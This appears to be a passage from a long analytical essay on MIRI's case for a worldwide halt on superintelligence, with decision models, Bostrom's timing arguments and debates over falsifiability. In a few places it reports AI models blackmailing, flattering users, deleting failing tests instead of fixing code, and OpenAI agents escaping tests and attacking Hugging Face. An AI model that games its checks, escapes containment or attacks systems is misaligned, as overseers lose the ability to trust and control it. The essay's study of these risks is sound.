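Yudkowsky set out his view of institutions in his short 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*. One of its examples is about babies whom hospitals feed through a vein because they can't digest food. The usual formula had the wrong mix of fats, and some of the babies suffered brain or liver damage, or died. Doctors could have prevented this by using fats closer to those in breast milk. Yudkowsky rejected the cynical explanation that the parents didn't really care.

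Yudkowsky sorts the causes of such failures into three groups. In the first, the people who make decisions don't benefit from deciding well. In the second, someone knows something important but can't convince the people who need to know it. The third, which he emphasises most, is bad Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, though the result may be terrible for everyone involved.

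In the case of the formula, babies can go on dying even when doctors, regulators, researchers and parents all behave reasonably. A doctor who uses an unapproved product may risk her career. A regulator can expect more blame for approving a harmful product than for delaying a good one. A researcher may earn little credit for running a large trial of something specialists already believe, and parents may not know that another formula exists.

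Such failures don't always last. Hospitals could halve infections from central lines, which are tubes placed in large veins, by enforcing a five-item checklist that included hand-washing, but for years most didn't. When Yudkowsky looked again in 2015, more hospitals had adopted such precautions, and infections had fallen by 43 per cent across the United States.

In both examples, the technology works but institutions are too slow to use it. Yudkowsky fears that institutions will move too fast with AI, but the cause could be the same, since a company that stops alone may lose its customers without making anyone safer.

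It is easy to see incompetence where there isn't any. Yudkowsky's *Inadequate Equilibria* accuses the Bank of Japan of costing the country trillions of dollars through bad monetary policy. *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (Barnett, 2023) argues that he made an error here that undermines a key point of the book.

### A textbook and an invented world

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that a textbook from the future might let people build an aligned superintelligence in six months, which suggests that he does not think the technology is inherently uncontrollable. He illustrates the idea with an episode from the history of neural networks. Each unit in a network applies a simple function to its input before passing the result on. For decades, most researchers used a function called a sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Later they found that a much simpler function,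 which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, worked better.

Networks learn by passing a correction backwards through their layers, and each layer multiplies the correction by the slope of its function. A sigmoid's slope is never more than 0.25. After ten layers, ignoring the strengths of the connections, the correction has shrunk to at most

0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.000001

of its original size, so the early layers learn almost nothing. The simpler function has a slope of 1 for positive inputs, so the correction can arrive undiminished. Yudkowsky thinks that alignment may have equally simple solutions, but that people will make their first critical try with the equivalent of sigmoids.

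The remark is about knowledge. Without the textbook, a well-governed society would be as ignorant as a badly governed one, though it might be patient enough to write the textbook before building anything.

Yudkowsky has imagined such a society, called dath ilan, in his fiction. *How dath ilan coordinates around solving AI alignment* collects the relevant passages. A few generations before the stories take place, the highest of the Keepers, who specialise in dangerous ideas, secretly warned that world's nine legislators. Together they called a closed emergency meeting of its 324 representatives. The Keeper asked them to slow or halt several major technologies, and to enforce this with far more electronic surveillance than anyone had considered allowing. About a fifth of the smartest people would pretend to retire or burn out, then work on a secret project under maximum security.

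Computing progress stalled, and ordinary citizens never heard anyone discuss dangerous AI. Schools and the press still taught the theory of self-modifying agents, perhaps so that as many people as possible would check it for mistakes.

In one story, prediction markets give a 97 per cent chance that dath ilan will eventually revive the people it has frozen at death. According to a note in the compilation, Yudkowsky confirmed that this meant dath ilan would solve alignment in 97 per cent of worlds, or odds of about 32 to 1. MIRI's research leaders give humanity less than a 10 per cent chance of survival without a strong government response, or odds below 1 to 9. By these estimates, the odds of survival are almost 300 times as high in dath ilan, though AI is just as hard to align there.

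A story can't show that any society would behave like this, but it shows what its author thinks a competent society would do. Dath ilan has excellent institutions, and it still stops rather than build a superintelligence while it is ignorant. Its methods are unattractive, though. The representatives had to act without hearing the full reasoning, and a character in one story admits that corrupt Keepers could steer the whole civilization. MIRI's campaign, by contrast, is public, and its draft treaty relies on inspectors from rival countries instead of trusted guardians.

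### One careful project

If bad institutions were the whole problem, a good one might solve it. Governments could ban all other frontier development and give a single international project as much time as it needed. Several people have proposed something like this under the name "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* mentions a catalogue of fourteen proposals and three existing projects that use the label, for purposes ranging from testing models to building them jointly. It instead favors a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities.

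In September 2025 MIRI rejected the single project on the grounds that it would most likely kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares give their reasons in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*, on the website for their book. Their main reason is that nobody knows how to build AI safely. They compare the problem to alchemy. Alchemists could not have turned lead into gold even if they had pooled their efforts and followed the best plan they could all agree on.

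Their other reason is institutional. The project's director would have to reject thousands of promising research proposals over several decades, while scientists offered cures for cancer in return for a little more freedom. Yudkowsky and Soares fear the job would go to someone who thought it consisted of approving research. In January 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* after three delays in quick succession, and it broke apart, killing the crew. That April, the operators at Chernobyl went ahead with a safety test that had failed to produce a result in 1982, 1984 and 1985. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a fourth postponement would have been embarrassing in both cases. They admit they know less about bureaucracies than about AI, and two accidents are a small sample.

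Still, a small chance of error adds up. Suppose the director receives 100 dangerous proposals a year for thirty years and rejects each one with 99.9 per cent reliability. The chance of rejecting all 3,000 is

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 per cent. The same worry applies to MIRI's own draft agreement, whose technical body could approve some training runs and make exceptions for others. One bad decision there should do less damage, because the body would mostly be considering small models and narrow tools, while the single project would be trying to build a superintelligence.

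*AGI Ruin* separates the two difficulties more clearly. There is a time limit, because other people will build a dangerous AI if the careful ones wait, and the first critical try has to succeed. Yudkowsky wrote that either alone would be a terrible threat to humanity. A single project that enforced a worldwide ban would remove the time limit, but its researchers would still have to succeed on the first critical try.

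He sees little value in better company culture for the same reason. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* reports that he thinks a "good" team might be slightly less dangerous than a bad one, but that the result would be the same.

| Object of pessimism | The view of MIRI's writers | Main texts |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | People following ordinary incentives often produce disasters that none of them want | *Inadequate Equilibria*, the dath ilan stories, the examples of Chernobyl and *Challenger* |
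| Present scientific knowledge | Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, however well they organise the work | *AGI Ruin*, the alchemist comparison |
| The technology itself | People could build it safely with enough knowledge, and should do so eventually | The textbook remark, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies |

In his TIME article, however, Yudkowsky wrote that surviving a superhuman AI would probably require systems that were not "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers", which is what today's AIs are. He is therefore pessimistic about one kind of AI technology, on which companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars. Readers who think superintelligence can only come from that kind will find little reassurance in his hopes for a different design.

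In MIRI's view, building a superintelligence would be fatal because researchers don't know how to make one safe, and people might build one anyway because institutions fail to stop them. In dath ilan, Eliezer Yudkowsky's fictional civilization, researchers lack this knowledge for generations, but nobody dies as a result because institutions prevent anyone from building a superintelligence before it can be made safe.

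### Too incompetent to build, too incompetent to ban

Critics can fairly object that MIRI's position is inconsistent, because a society too incompetent to build AI safely should also be too incompetent to agree to a ban. If hospitals took years to enforce hand-washing, governments seem unlikely to maintain a worldwide ban on superintelligence for decades.

The usual reply is that stopping is much easier than aligning, and that institutions that can't align a superintelligence can still decline to build one. Governments often ban things and copy one another's bans. A ban also leaves room for error, which an alignment team doesn't have on its first critical try. If governments set the limit on training ten times lower than necessary, they lose some useful AI but the ban still works. If they find a loophole, they can close it, provided nobody has already used it to finish a superintelligence.

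Yudkowsky's three causes of failure are also less of an obstacle to a treaty than the objection implies. A superintelligence would kill presidents and their children along with everyone else, so leaders would benefit from deciding well. A treaty is a standard way out of a bad equilibrium because it lets everyone change at once. The remaining problem is information, since each government would have to believe that the danger was real and that the others were keeping their promises.

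In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares concede that a reckless government might build a superintelligence if it expected a 95 per cent chance of great wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They answer that the real odds are far worse, and that leaders who understood this would not want to cheat on a ban. But a leader who believed Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 per cent instead of MIRI's would see odds much closer to those a reckless government might accept.

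Scott Alexander raised a related problem in his review of the book on Astral Codex Ten, asking how the major countries would all come to agree on arms control. He had never doubted that they could run a decent system once they agreed, since they have done so several times. The book mostly proposes ordinary politics, in which officials signal that they are open to a treaty and everyone else talks, protests and votes. Alexander found some hope in public opinion, because more than two-thirds of Americans with an opinion on AI were against it.

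The Chinese and American governments have sent mixed signals. A memo that MIRI updated in October 2026 lists Chinese statements since 2017 expressing willingness to engage on global AI governance. Transformer's *The UN can take on AI without Trump* reports that in September 2025 the American official Michael Kratsios told the Security Council, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. That same week, Trump promised an AI system for verifying compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, so his administration did not object to every kind of international inspection.

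David Dalrymple, the British programme director, answers the two questions in the opposite way from MIRI. He once designed a safety plan for a world whose governments made everyone use AI safely. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he now thinks that kind of cooperation is out of reach, and expects rogue AIs to appear alongside many aligned ones. He has become more hopeful about alignment and less hopeful about governments. Anyone who agrees with him can think stopping is the harder task, so the reply to the inconsistency objection fails for them.

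So MIRI's position is consistent. If humanity has a 1 per cent chance of aligning a superintelligence in time and a 5 per cent chance of agreeing to wait, it is unlikely to manage either but should still try to wait. But the case for a halt then depends on comparing two small probabilities that nobody has measured.

### Eighty years of nuclear weapons

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?* offers nuclear weapons as evidence that such restraint can work. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have them by the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. South Africa built six bombs, dismantled them and joined the treaty in 1991. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

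North Korea is the clearest failure. It joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Other governments had suspected it of pursuing nuclear weapons for more than a decade, so their main difficulty was stopping the programme rather than detecting it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that North Korea has never used its bombs, because its leaders don't want to die in a nuclear war.

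The reassuring record on nuclear weapons doesn't carry over to AI. A country can build a bomb and leave it in storage for decades, so the world gets a second chance to prevent disaster after a treaty fails. The nuclear system therefore counts as a success even with nine nuclear powers. On MIRI's view, building a superintelligence is already the disaster, so an AI ban would fail the first time anyone built one.

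A ban could do better if more governments were willing to enforce it. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the limited American strike on Iran in June 2025, which was meant to disrupt Iran's ability to make nuclear weapons. The strike shows that a government may use force to prevent proliferation, though it does not show that force works, and Iran had no bomb to retaliate with.

Dangerous AI work may also be harder to detect. One commenter on Astral Codex Ten called nuclear weapons "the _easy_ case", because seismic instruments on the other side of the world can detect a test, while a programmer can improve an algorithm undetected. Another answered that inspectors needn't watch every programmer if they can stop the improved algorithm from spreading or running on a large cluster. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, accepts that inspectors would have trouble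 telling benign AI work from dangerous work. Uranium enrichment has civilian uses too, but a data centre can switch from benign to dangerous work without changing its buildings.

How much this matters depends on how many countries could break the ban. If n countries are able to build a superintelligence, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in any given year, the chance that none does in thirty years is 0.999^(30n).

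| Countries able to build one | Chance that the ban holds for thirty years |
|---|---|
| 5 | 86% |
| 20 | 55% |
| 190 | 0.3% |

### Whether chips make a treaty enforceable

Few countries can train frontier AI today because training needs huge numbers of advanced chips, and a handful of companies control their production. *AGI Governance Through Multi-Sovereign Deterrence* argues that this concentration makes it feasible to verify where computing power is and where it goes. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected computers to improve until a lone hacker could build an AI, and in 2010 he and his colleagues doubted that governments could enforce a treaty. Neither text discussed how few companies might control the supply of chips.

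But this doesn't fully explain why MIRI changed its mind. The same few companies already dominated the industry in 2022, when Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that nobody could simply decide not to build AGI because "GPUs are everywhere". Less than a year later, he was asking governments to track every GPU sold. The supply of chips had hardly changed in between, but ChatGPT had alarmed the public and he had run out of other plans.

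His older objection was also about software, which the concentration of chip production does not restrict. MIRI's draft agreement assumed that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. A month later, in December 2025, the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an analysis suggesting the fall might be sixtyfold for "catch-up" progress, in which developers match an ability that others already have. At that rate, a training run at the agreement's upper limit would fit under its approval threshold in less than fourteen months, instead of a little over four years.

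A treaty would probably lower the rate, since there would be no new frontier models to copy and much of the research would also be banned. The research ban is therefore at least as important as the chip controls, and governments have much less experience of enforcing anything like it. The old objection has a good answer for the largest training runs, because they need equipment that inspectors can find. MIRI accepts that controlling algorithms would be difficult, but has decided to try anyway.

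The chip controls may not last either. Dalrymple gave up on worldwide cooperation partly because of China's effort to end its dependence on foreign chips. If that effort succeeds, governments could no longer control supply through Western companies and their allies alone, though Washington and Beijing could still control it by agreement. Clark, the Anthropic co-founder, has quoted researchers who studied what a halt would require. They want international tracking of AI hardware to begin soon, because it "will only become more difficult if delayed".

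## How one goal can recommend first racing and then stopping

A person can want the same thing for decades and still have good reason to switch from building AI to opposing it. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky defined failure as any event that destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System and so prevented the Singularity forever. Suppose someone shares that goal today, cares about nothing else, and must choose between building a superintelligence now and trying to arrange a worldwide halt. By the rule Yudkowsky used in 2000, they should choose whichever gives the better chance of success.

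### A model of the choice

Let *a* be the chance of a good outcome if people build the superintelligence now. If they try for a halt instead, it holds with probability *s* and lasts *T* years. Each of those years brings a probability *h* of some other catastrophe that ends humanity's hopes. If humanity gets through them all, people build the superintelligence and succeed with probability *b*. If the halt fails, somebody builds one anyway, and the chance of a good outcome is *c*. Halting is better when

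s(1 − h)^T b + (1 − s)c > a.

The three examples below are illustrations, and the numbers are not anyone's stated estimates.

| | Dangerous world | Hard alignment | Easy alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, success if built now | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| *b*, success after the halt | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| *h*, yearly risk of another catastrophe | 10% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| *T*, length of the halt in years | 20 | 50 | 50 |
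| *s*, chance that the halt holds | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| *c*, success if the halt fails | Not needed | 0.04 | 0.85 |
| **Chance of success if people halt** | **0.11** | **0.18** | **0.85** |
| **Better choice** | **Build** | **Halt** | **Build** |

In the dangerous world, humanity has only a 12 per cent chance of surviving the twenty years, so it hardly matters that AI would be much safer afterwards. If the yearly risk *h* were 0.2 per cent instead of 10, halting would give an 86 per cent chance of success. Halting is the better choice when *h* is below about 3 per cent.

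When alignment is hard, the chance of success with a halt is

0.2 × 0.998⁵⁰ × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.04 ≈ 0.18,

which is poor but more than three times the chance without one. Here the low value of *a* decides. Building now will almost certainly fail, so even an unreliable halt is an improvement.

The easy-alignment example has the same governments and outside dangers, but building now succeeds nine times in ten. With *a* that high, building now is the better choice, because waiting can add very little. Even a halt that was certain to hold would give only a 0.86 chance of success, compared with 0.9 for building now.

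These calculations leave out how good a superintelligence would be because it doesn't affect the choice. If success is worth *V* and failure is worth nothing, building now is worth *aV*, and halting is worth its own chance of success times *V*. Both options are multiplied by *V*, so the better one is the same whether *V* is 100 or a trillion. A person's support for a halt therefore doesn't show how much good they hope superintelligence could do.

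This is true only of people who eventually want a superintelligence. Bernie Sanders, who objects to anything surpassing humanity, might consider even a safe one worse than none. He would then prefer whatever made it less likely.

### When an unlikely halt is worth attempting

The same inequality shows how likely a halt must be to hold before it is worth trying for:

s > (a − c) ÷ ((1 − h)^T b − c).

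The numerator, *a* − *c*, is what people lose by trying for a halt and failing. In the hard-alignment example they lose one percentage point, so a halt is worth attempting if it has more than about a 1.5 per cent chance of holding.

Now suppose a careful team has a 30 per cent chance of building AI safely, and a failed halt would cut this to 20 per cent by giving the lead to careless projects, as Yudkowsky feared in 2001. With the other inputs unchanged, a halt is worth attempting only if it has at least a 19 per cent chance of holding. Someone who always put that chance at 5 per cent should oppose the attempt while they trust the careful team, and support it once they lose that trust.

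This may explain why Yudkowsky, who decided in 2002 that alignment was extremely hard, didn't call for a halt until 2023. Once his research programme had failed, he had much less to lose by asking governments for a halt, even if he trusted them no more than before. ChatGPT had also raised MIRI's hopes for diplomacy a little.

People can use a model with six unmeasured inputs to justify almost any policy, and they can choose the inputs after they have made up their minds. The model therefore shows only that the change from building to halting can be consistent. The order of events is better evidence about MIRI's reasons. More than three years before it made a halt its aim, MIRI admitted that its main research had failed.

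### The nine cases compared

The five beliefs from the beginning roughly match parts of the model. The value of superintelligence is *V*, the difficulty of making it safe determines *a* and *b*, and a deadline set by some other danger means a high *h*. Trust in governments and builders affects *s*, *a* and *c*. The last belief, about what to do, should follow from the other four.

| Case | Value of a safe superintelligence | Difficulty of making it safe | Source of the deadline | Whom to trust | What to do |
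|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Plan to Singularity*, 2000 | Immense | Low | War fought with nanotechnology | A small private group | Build by 2010 |
| Friendly AI, 2001–2010 | Immense | A modest extra task in 2001, extreme after 2002 | Nanotechnology, then careless AI projects | One careful team | Solve safety, then build first |
| MIRI's research, 2013–2022 | Immense | Very high, and nearly hopeless by 2022 | Other AI developers | A careful project that did not yet exist | Work out the theory for whoever builds |
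| AI companies, from 2010 | Immense | Manageable with care and experiments | Rival developers | Themselves, more than their rivals | Build at the frontier |
| Calls to stop, spring 2023 | Great, according to the pause letter | Uncertain in the letter; decades of work for Yudkowsky | The race between AI companies | Outside experts and governments | Pause for six months (letter) or halt (Yudkowsky) |
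| Hinton and Bengio, from 2023 | Great, though Hinton doubts AI was worth inventing | High but perhaps solvable | Rapid progress in AI | Regulators and independent testers | Slow down, test first, ban superintelligence |
| MIRI, from 2024 | Immense | Perhaps generations of work | AI itself | No builder; governments, with little confidence | Halt |
| Campaign for a legal ban, 2025–2026 | Supporters disagree | Unsolved | AI companies' progress | Legislatures and coalitions of states | Prohibit superintelligence |
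| Laboratory staff, 2026 | Great, according to their open letter | From manageable to no known plan | Rivals and self-improving AI | Staff disagree | Prepare to slow down, stay or resign |

A halt to AI development in 2000 would have left the danger of nanotechnology in place. The people who hurry to build AI today mostly fear another AI developer. A worldwide halt would stop that developer too, so fear of rivals is a reason to oppose a halt only if it would fail or would bind only careful developers.

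In the model, the disagreement between the AI companies and MIRI about how hard alignment is would be enough to make the companies build and MIRI halt.

### The people who die during the delay

The model treats success in fifty years as equal to success today, although most people now alive would be dead by then. In 2000, Yudkowsky counted such deaths among the harms of delay. Nick Bostrom has written two papers on this problem, and they support different conclusions.

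In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises the earlier result as showing that even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk. For example, if humanity's future could last a billion years, cutting the chance of losing it by one percentage point saves an expected ten million years, while a fifty-year halt uses up only fifty years.

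This supports an indefinite halt of almost any length, as long as it makes AI safer and eventually ends. A halt that never ended would forfeit nearly all of that future, so anyone persuaded by the argument should care a great deal about how governments would lift it. Other dangers also limit the wait. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), the best time to stop waiting is when the proportional yearly gain in safety falls to the yearly risk of another catastrophe. If the chance of success is 50 per cent and that yearly risk is 0.2 per cent, another year is worthwhile only if it adds at least 0.1 percentage points to the chance of success.

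In his 2026 paper, Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, so he compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and *x* is the risk that everyone dies, launching gives people more years when

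(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. By this test, even someone who put the risk at 95 per cent should launch rather than give up superintelligence for ever. The result depends heavily on the promised medicine. If a superintelligence would extend life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk is 33 per cent.

People can also wait for safety research to reduce the risk. The table shows the best waiting time in Bostrom's model if the risk starts at 95 per cent, which is close to what MIRI's leaders believe. With a 3 per cent discount rate, each year of life counts for about 3 per cent less than the year before, so distant centuries matter much less.

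| Yearly fall in the risk | Best wait without discounting | Best wait with a 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Never launch |
| 0.1% | 17 years | 784 years |
| 1% | 31 years | 93 years |
| 10% | 15 years | 17 years |
| 50% | 5 years | 5 years |

Most of these figures come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The 31 years comes from the paper's formula, because the table gives 14.3 years there, which is the figure for a starting risk of 80 per cent.

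So a person with MIRI's beliefs could support a halt lasting decades even if they cared only about people alive today, but they would end it much sooner than MIRI would. In Bostrom's model, they would launch after the 31-year wait, even though the risk of killing everyone would still be 69 per cent. Another year of research would then save fewer expected years of life than people would lose by waiting.

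The three examples from the first table give the same answers when scored by Bostrom's life expectancies, but the two ways of counting disagree in less extreme cases. With the hard-alignment values of *b* and *h*, a fifty-year halt that is certain to hold gives humanity a 72 per cent chance of success, but only about a quarter of the people now alive would live to see it end. Averaged over everyone now alive, the halt is worth about 318 years of life, the same as a 23 per cent chance of living 1,400 years. If the chance of success today is 50 per cent, someone who counts all future generations should therefore halt, while someone who counts only living people should build.

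### A short pause at the end

Bostrom advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly until they can build AGI, then pausing for months or a few years before deploying it fully. He expects safety research to go fastest during the pause, because researchers could test the real system and use it to help them. MIRI wants governments to stop developers well before they can build AGI. Bostrom's plan works only if researchers can study a finished AGI without it escaping, and the OpenAI agents that broke out of their tests in July 2026 are a reason to doubt this.

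He is most comfortable with a leading company using its lead to pause for safety work, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He worries most that a worldwide ban would become permanent, because no country would be left where development could continue. Officials might postpone the launch each time the date arrived. In the hard-alignment example, however, trying for a halt is still the better choice unless a halt that held would have more than about an 88 per cent chance of becoming permanent.

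In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Olle Haggstrom objects that Bostrom ignores consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble, and he expects most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life. Many people also care about what happens after they die. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* added that any earlier generation could have used the same reasoning to risk everything for a slim chance of immortality. If ten successive generations had each accepted a 50 per cent risk, humanity would have had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving.

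Bostrom replied that he would not endorse counting only living people, all things considered, but had worked out the consequences of that view because it might be part of a better one. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote a critical review of MIRI's book, goes further. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* (2026), he rejects the argument of "Astronomical Waste" and says he thinks harm to people alive today should settle the question.

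Better medicine would make the two papers easier to reconcile. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, they would lose less by waiting fifty years for safer AI than they would now lose by waiting ten. MIRI's draft treaty permits narrow AI for medical research, so some of that progress could continue during a halt. Another commenter complained that Bostrom had treated such medical progress as a side case and never estimated how likely it was.

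## Do halt advocates still want the future they set out to build?

A long halt would most harm people alive now who might otherwise have lived until a superintelligence could cure them. In his 2007 essay *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism*, Yudkowsky argues that it is good to save people at any age. He imagines finding a six-year-old girl unconscious on a railway line. Almost everyone agrees that it is good to save her, and to cure a sick man of 45. He then asks why it should be less good to save someone of 95, or to restore a 120-year-old to full health if medicine ever allows it. Anyone who thinks life stops being good at some age has to say which age and why.

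He reasons the same way about intelligence. If we should protect a boy from lead that would lower his IQ from 120 to 110, we should also be glad to raise his sister's from 110 to 120, provided the treatment has no side effects. He sees no point at which such improvements should stop, and defines transhumanism as "loving life without special exceptions and without upper bound".

### What Yudkowsky and Soares still hope for

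Yudkowsky has disowned much of his early work, but not this essay. The writings he calls obsolete date from 2002 or earlier. He has also told readers to forget the word "Singularity" because it has picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations". In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, on the website for his 2025 book with Soares, he describes himself as a former "accelerationist" who wanted AI as quickly as possible until he recognised that alignment "didn't come free". The same page says he and Soares still dream of transhumanist futures.

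Yudkowsky and Soares give some idea of these futures in *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another page on the site. They hope people will explore new worlds, transform themselves and live alongside strange minds that they have built or met among the stars. They would find it dystopian if twenty-first-century values stayed fixed for ever. In their book, they write that a machine could feel joy and marvel at the universe if people carefully built it to do so. A character in a parable Soares wrote in 2023 assumes that humanity will go on filling galaxies with happy civilisations. When Soares restated his warning for the news site Zeteo, he still limited it to AI made with "anything remotely like the current techniques".

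The website addresses "fellow technophiles", so its writers had a reason to stress the hopes they share with those readers. But they also take positions that are unlikely to win the campaign allies among people who distrust technology. *Are you anti-technology?* supports nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing people at death in the hope of reviving them later) and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It even applauds London's decision to burn huge amounts of coal, because industrialisation raised living standards, though it says the coal caused a lot of lung cancer.

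Yudkowsky has lost one of his early hopes, though. In 1999 he suggested defining morality as whatever a superintelligence would choose, which left him little ground for objecting if it chose to replace us. Some people still hold similar views. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone and took over. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* calls handing the world to smarter successors "our cosmic destiny and duty", though its author doesn't want them to wipe people out suddenly.

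Yudkowsky and Soares still want minds greater than ours to exist one day, but they don't expect greater intelligence to make the future good by itself. Yudkowsky had stopped expecting that about twenty years before he called for a halt. They argue that a superintelligence built in a hurry might not be conscious, and would probably use everything within reach for some purpose that neither humans nor aliens would value. In a parable by Soares, an AI fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows that nobody watches.

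### What a halt might cost

A person can sincerely hold all these hopes and still support a policy that stops them from coming true. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a beginner's guide for debaters, points out that people may be unable to show a superintelligence is safe without building one, so a ban that requires such proof "effectively becomes permanent".

Yudkowsky and Soares don't think a ban could last that long. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?* they argue that researchers would probably find much more efficient ways to build AI, or somebody would get round the ban. *Resources for Chapter 13*, also on their site, describes the time a ban would provide as "ultimately finite". This is only partly reassuring, because if the ban ends when a rogue laboratory has evaded it, the result is the disaster they fear. Humanity therefore has to find a better way out before then.

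Yudkowsky and Soares also address people who may die waiting. They say doctors can keep looking for cures with help from narrow AI, and the dying can have their brains preserved until medicine can revive them. They argue that this gives the sick better odds than a superintelligence that would kill them along with everyone else.

The hard-alignment example from the previous section gives a rough check on this claim. Building now had a 5 per cent chance of a good outcome, and trying for a halt had an 18 per cent chance. Someone who will die before the halt ends gains from it only if preservation works, so for that person the halt is better when the chance of successful preservation is above

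0.05 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 0.28.

Nobody has revived a preserved human brain, so 28 per cent is a high threshold. Most people who die have not arranged to be preserved. A halt harms them even if alignment is very hard, unless ordinary medicine advances quickly enough to save them.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody has asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. Nobody has asked the sick about a halt either, although most people in the Future of Life Institute's poll supported a ban on superintelligence.

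Yudkowsky and Soares would still let informed customers risk their own lives on a "mad invention". They object to gambling with the whole human species, and say they are not advocates of the precautionary principle or overregulation. So a loss of nerve may not explain why people who once planned to evade AI regulation now want governments to track advanced chips. *Stop AI*, a LessWrong post, makes a broader case that includes lost jobs and concentrated power, and argues that uncertainty about these harms "just means we shouldn't risk it". Someone persuaded by that argument might want to keep the halt even after scientists had solved alignment, and could use the same reasoning against many other inventions.

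### Whether any evidence could end the halt

A halt with stated conditions could still last forever if its supporters would never accept that the conditions had been met, so it matters whether their theory can be tested. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that it can't. They founded the AI company Mechanize, so they have an interest in the answer, but their arguments deserve a reply on their merits.

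Barnett and colleagues ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a theory that also predicts something about weaker systems, not for a murderous superintelligence as proof. The book's online supplement offers six kinds of bad behaviour as signs of "alien drives", including blackmail by Claude, antisemitic outbursts by Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, and ChatGPT's excessive flattery of its users. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of these are recognisably human and rare. They accept that an AI could behave well while hiding murderous plans, but they compare this to the possibility that a colleague who brings biscuits to the office is planning to poison everyone, which we don't believe without specific evidence.

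Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison between training and evolution. Natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain nothing the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts all the connections in a network directly, so they think it more closely resembles learning in a brain. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. If AIs are like that child, they will end up with roughly the values developers train them to have.

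They also don't see why people would get only one try. Microsoft is hard to shut down but couldn't conquer the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar stage, in which the AIs can resist some control but people can still correct them.

S.K., a LessWrong user, answered their essay point by point. S.K. argued that no known AI could survive without people, so none would gain anything by killing us now, and we can learn little from the fact that none has tried. GPT-4o also developed an obsession with spirals, which S.K. considered hard to explain as an ordinary human drive. Even if AIs had human drives, that would be little comfort to S.K. if aligning them were as hard as preventing Germans from embracing Nazism. In response to the lending example, S.K. pointed out that people have affairs even in cultures that condemn adultery.

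OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face eight months after the essay appeared. The attack was more serious than the chatbot flattery on the book's list, and it weakens the argument that AIs are safe because they rarely misbehave. But humans also break into computers and cover their tracks, so the attack doesn't show whether the agents' drives were alien.

Soares says his theory can be proved wrong. In *Interview with Nate Soares*, Raskin asked him when he would admit a mistake. Soares said that a full superintelligence running for a week without killing everyone would contradict his best guess, and that fifty years of survival "just shouldn't happen" on his models. He compared himself to the physicist Leo Szilard, who in 1933 could foresee something like nuclear weapons without knowing which country would build them or when.

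So the theory is falsifiable, but this test can't help decide when to end a halt, because somebody would have to build the superintelligence first. Physicists could check Szilard's idea on a small scale before anyone made a bomb. A commenter on MIRI's *The Problem* suggested something similar for AI. Researchers would develop methods that stop AIs from cheating on their tasks, then build slightly stronger models and check that the methods still worked. If the methods kept working until AIs could replace AI researchers, the commenter would expect them to survive another tenfold increase in effective computing power. The commenter was replying to an opponent who complained that present methods were already failing, since Claude Sonnet was deleting tests its code had failed instead of fixing the code.

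MIRI's proposed treaty would forbid much of this experiment, because it requires training stronger and stronger models. MIRI considers that too dangerous, but its critics would find the results more convincing than decades of theory. MIRI has suggested general conditions for resuming, but it hasn't named a specific result that would be enough. Barnett and colleagues are therefore wrong that nothing could refute the theory, but it is still unclear what could persuade MIRI to end a halt.

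### From nanotechnology to AI

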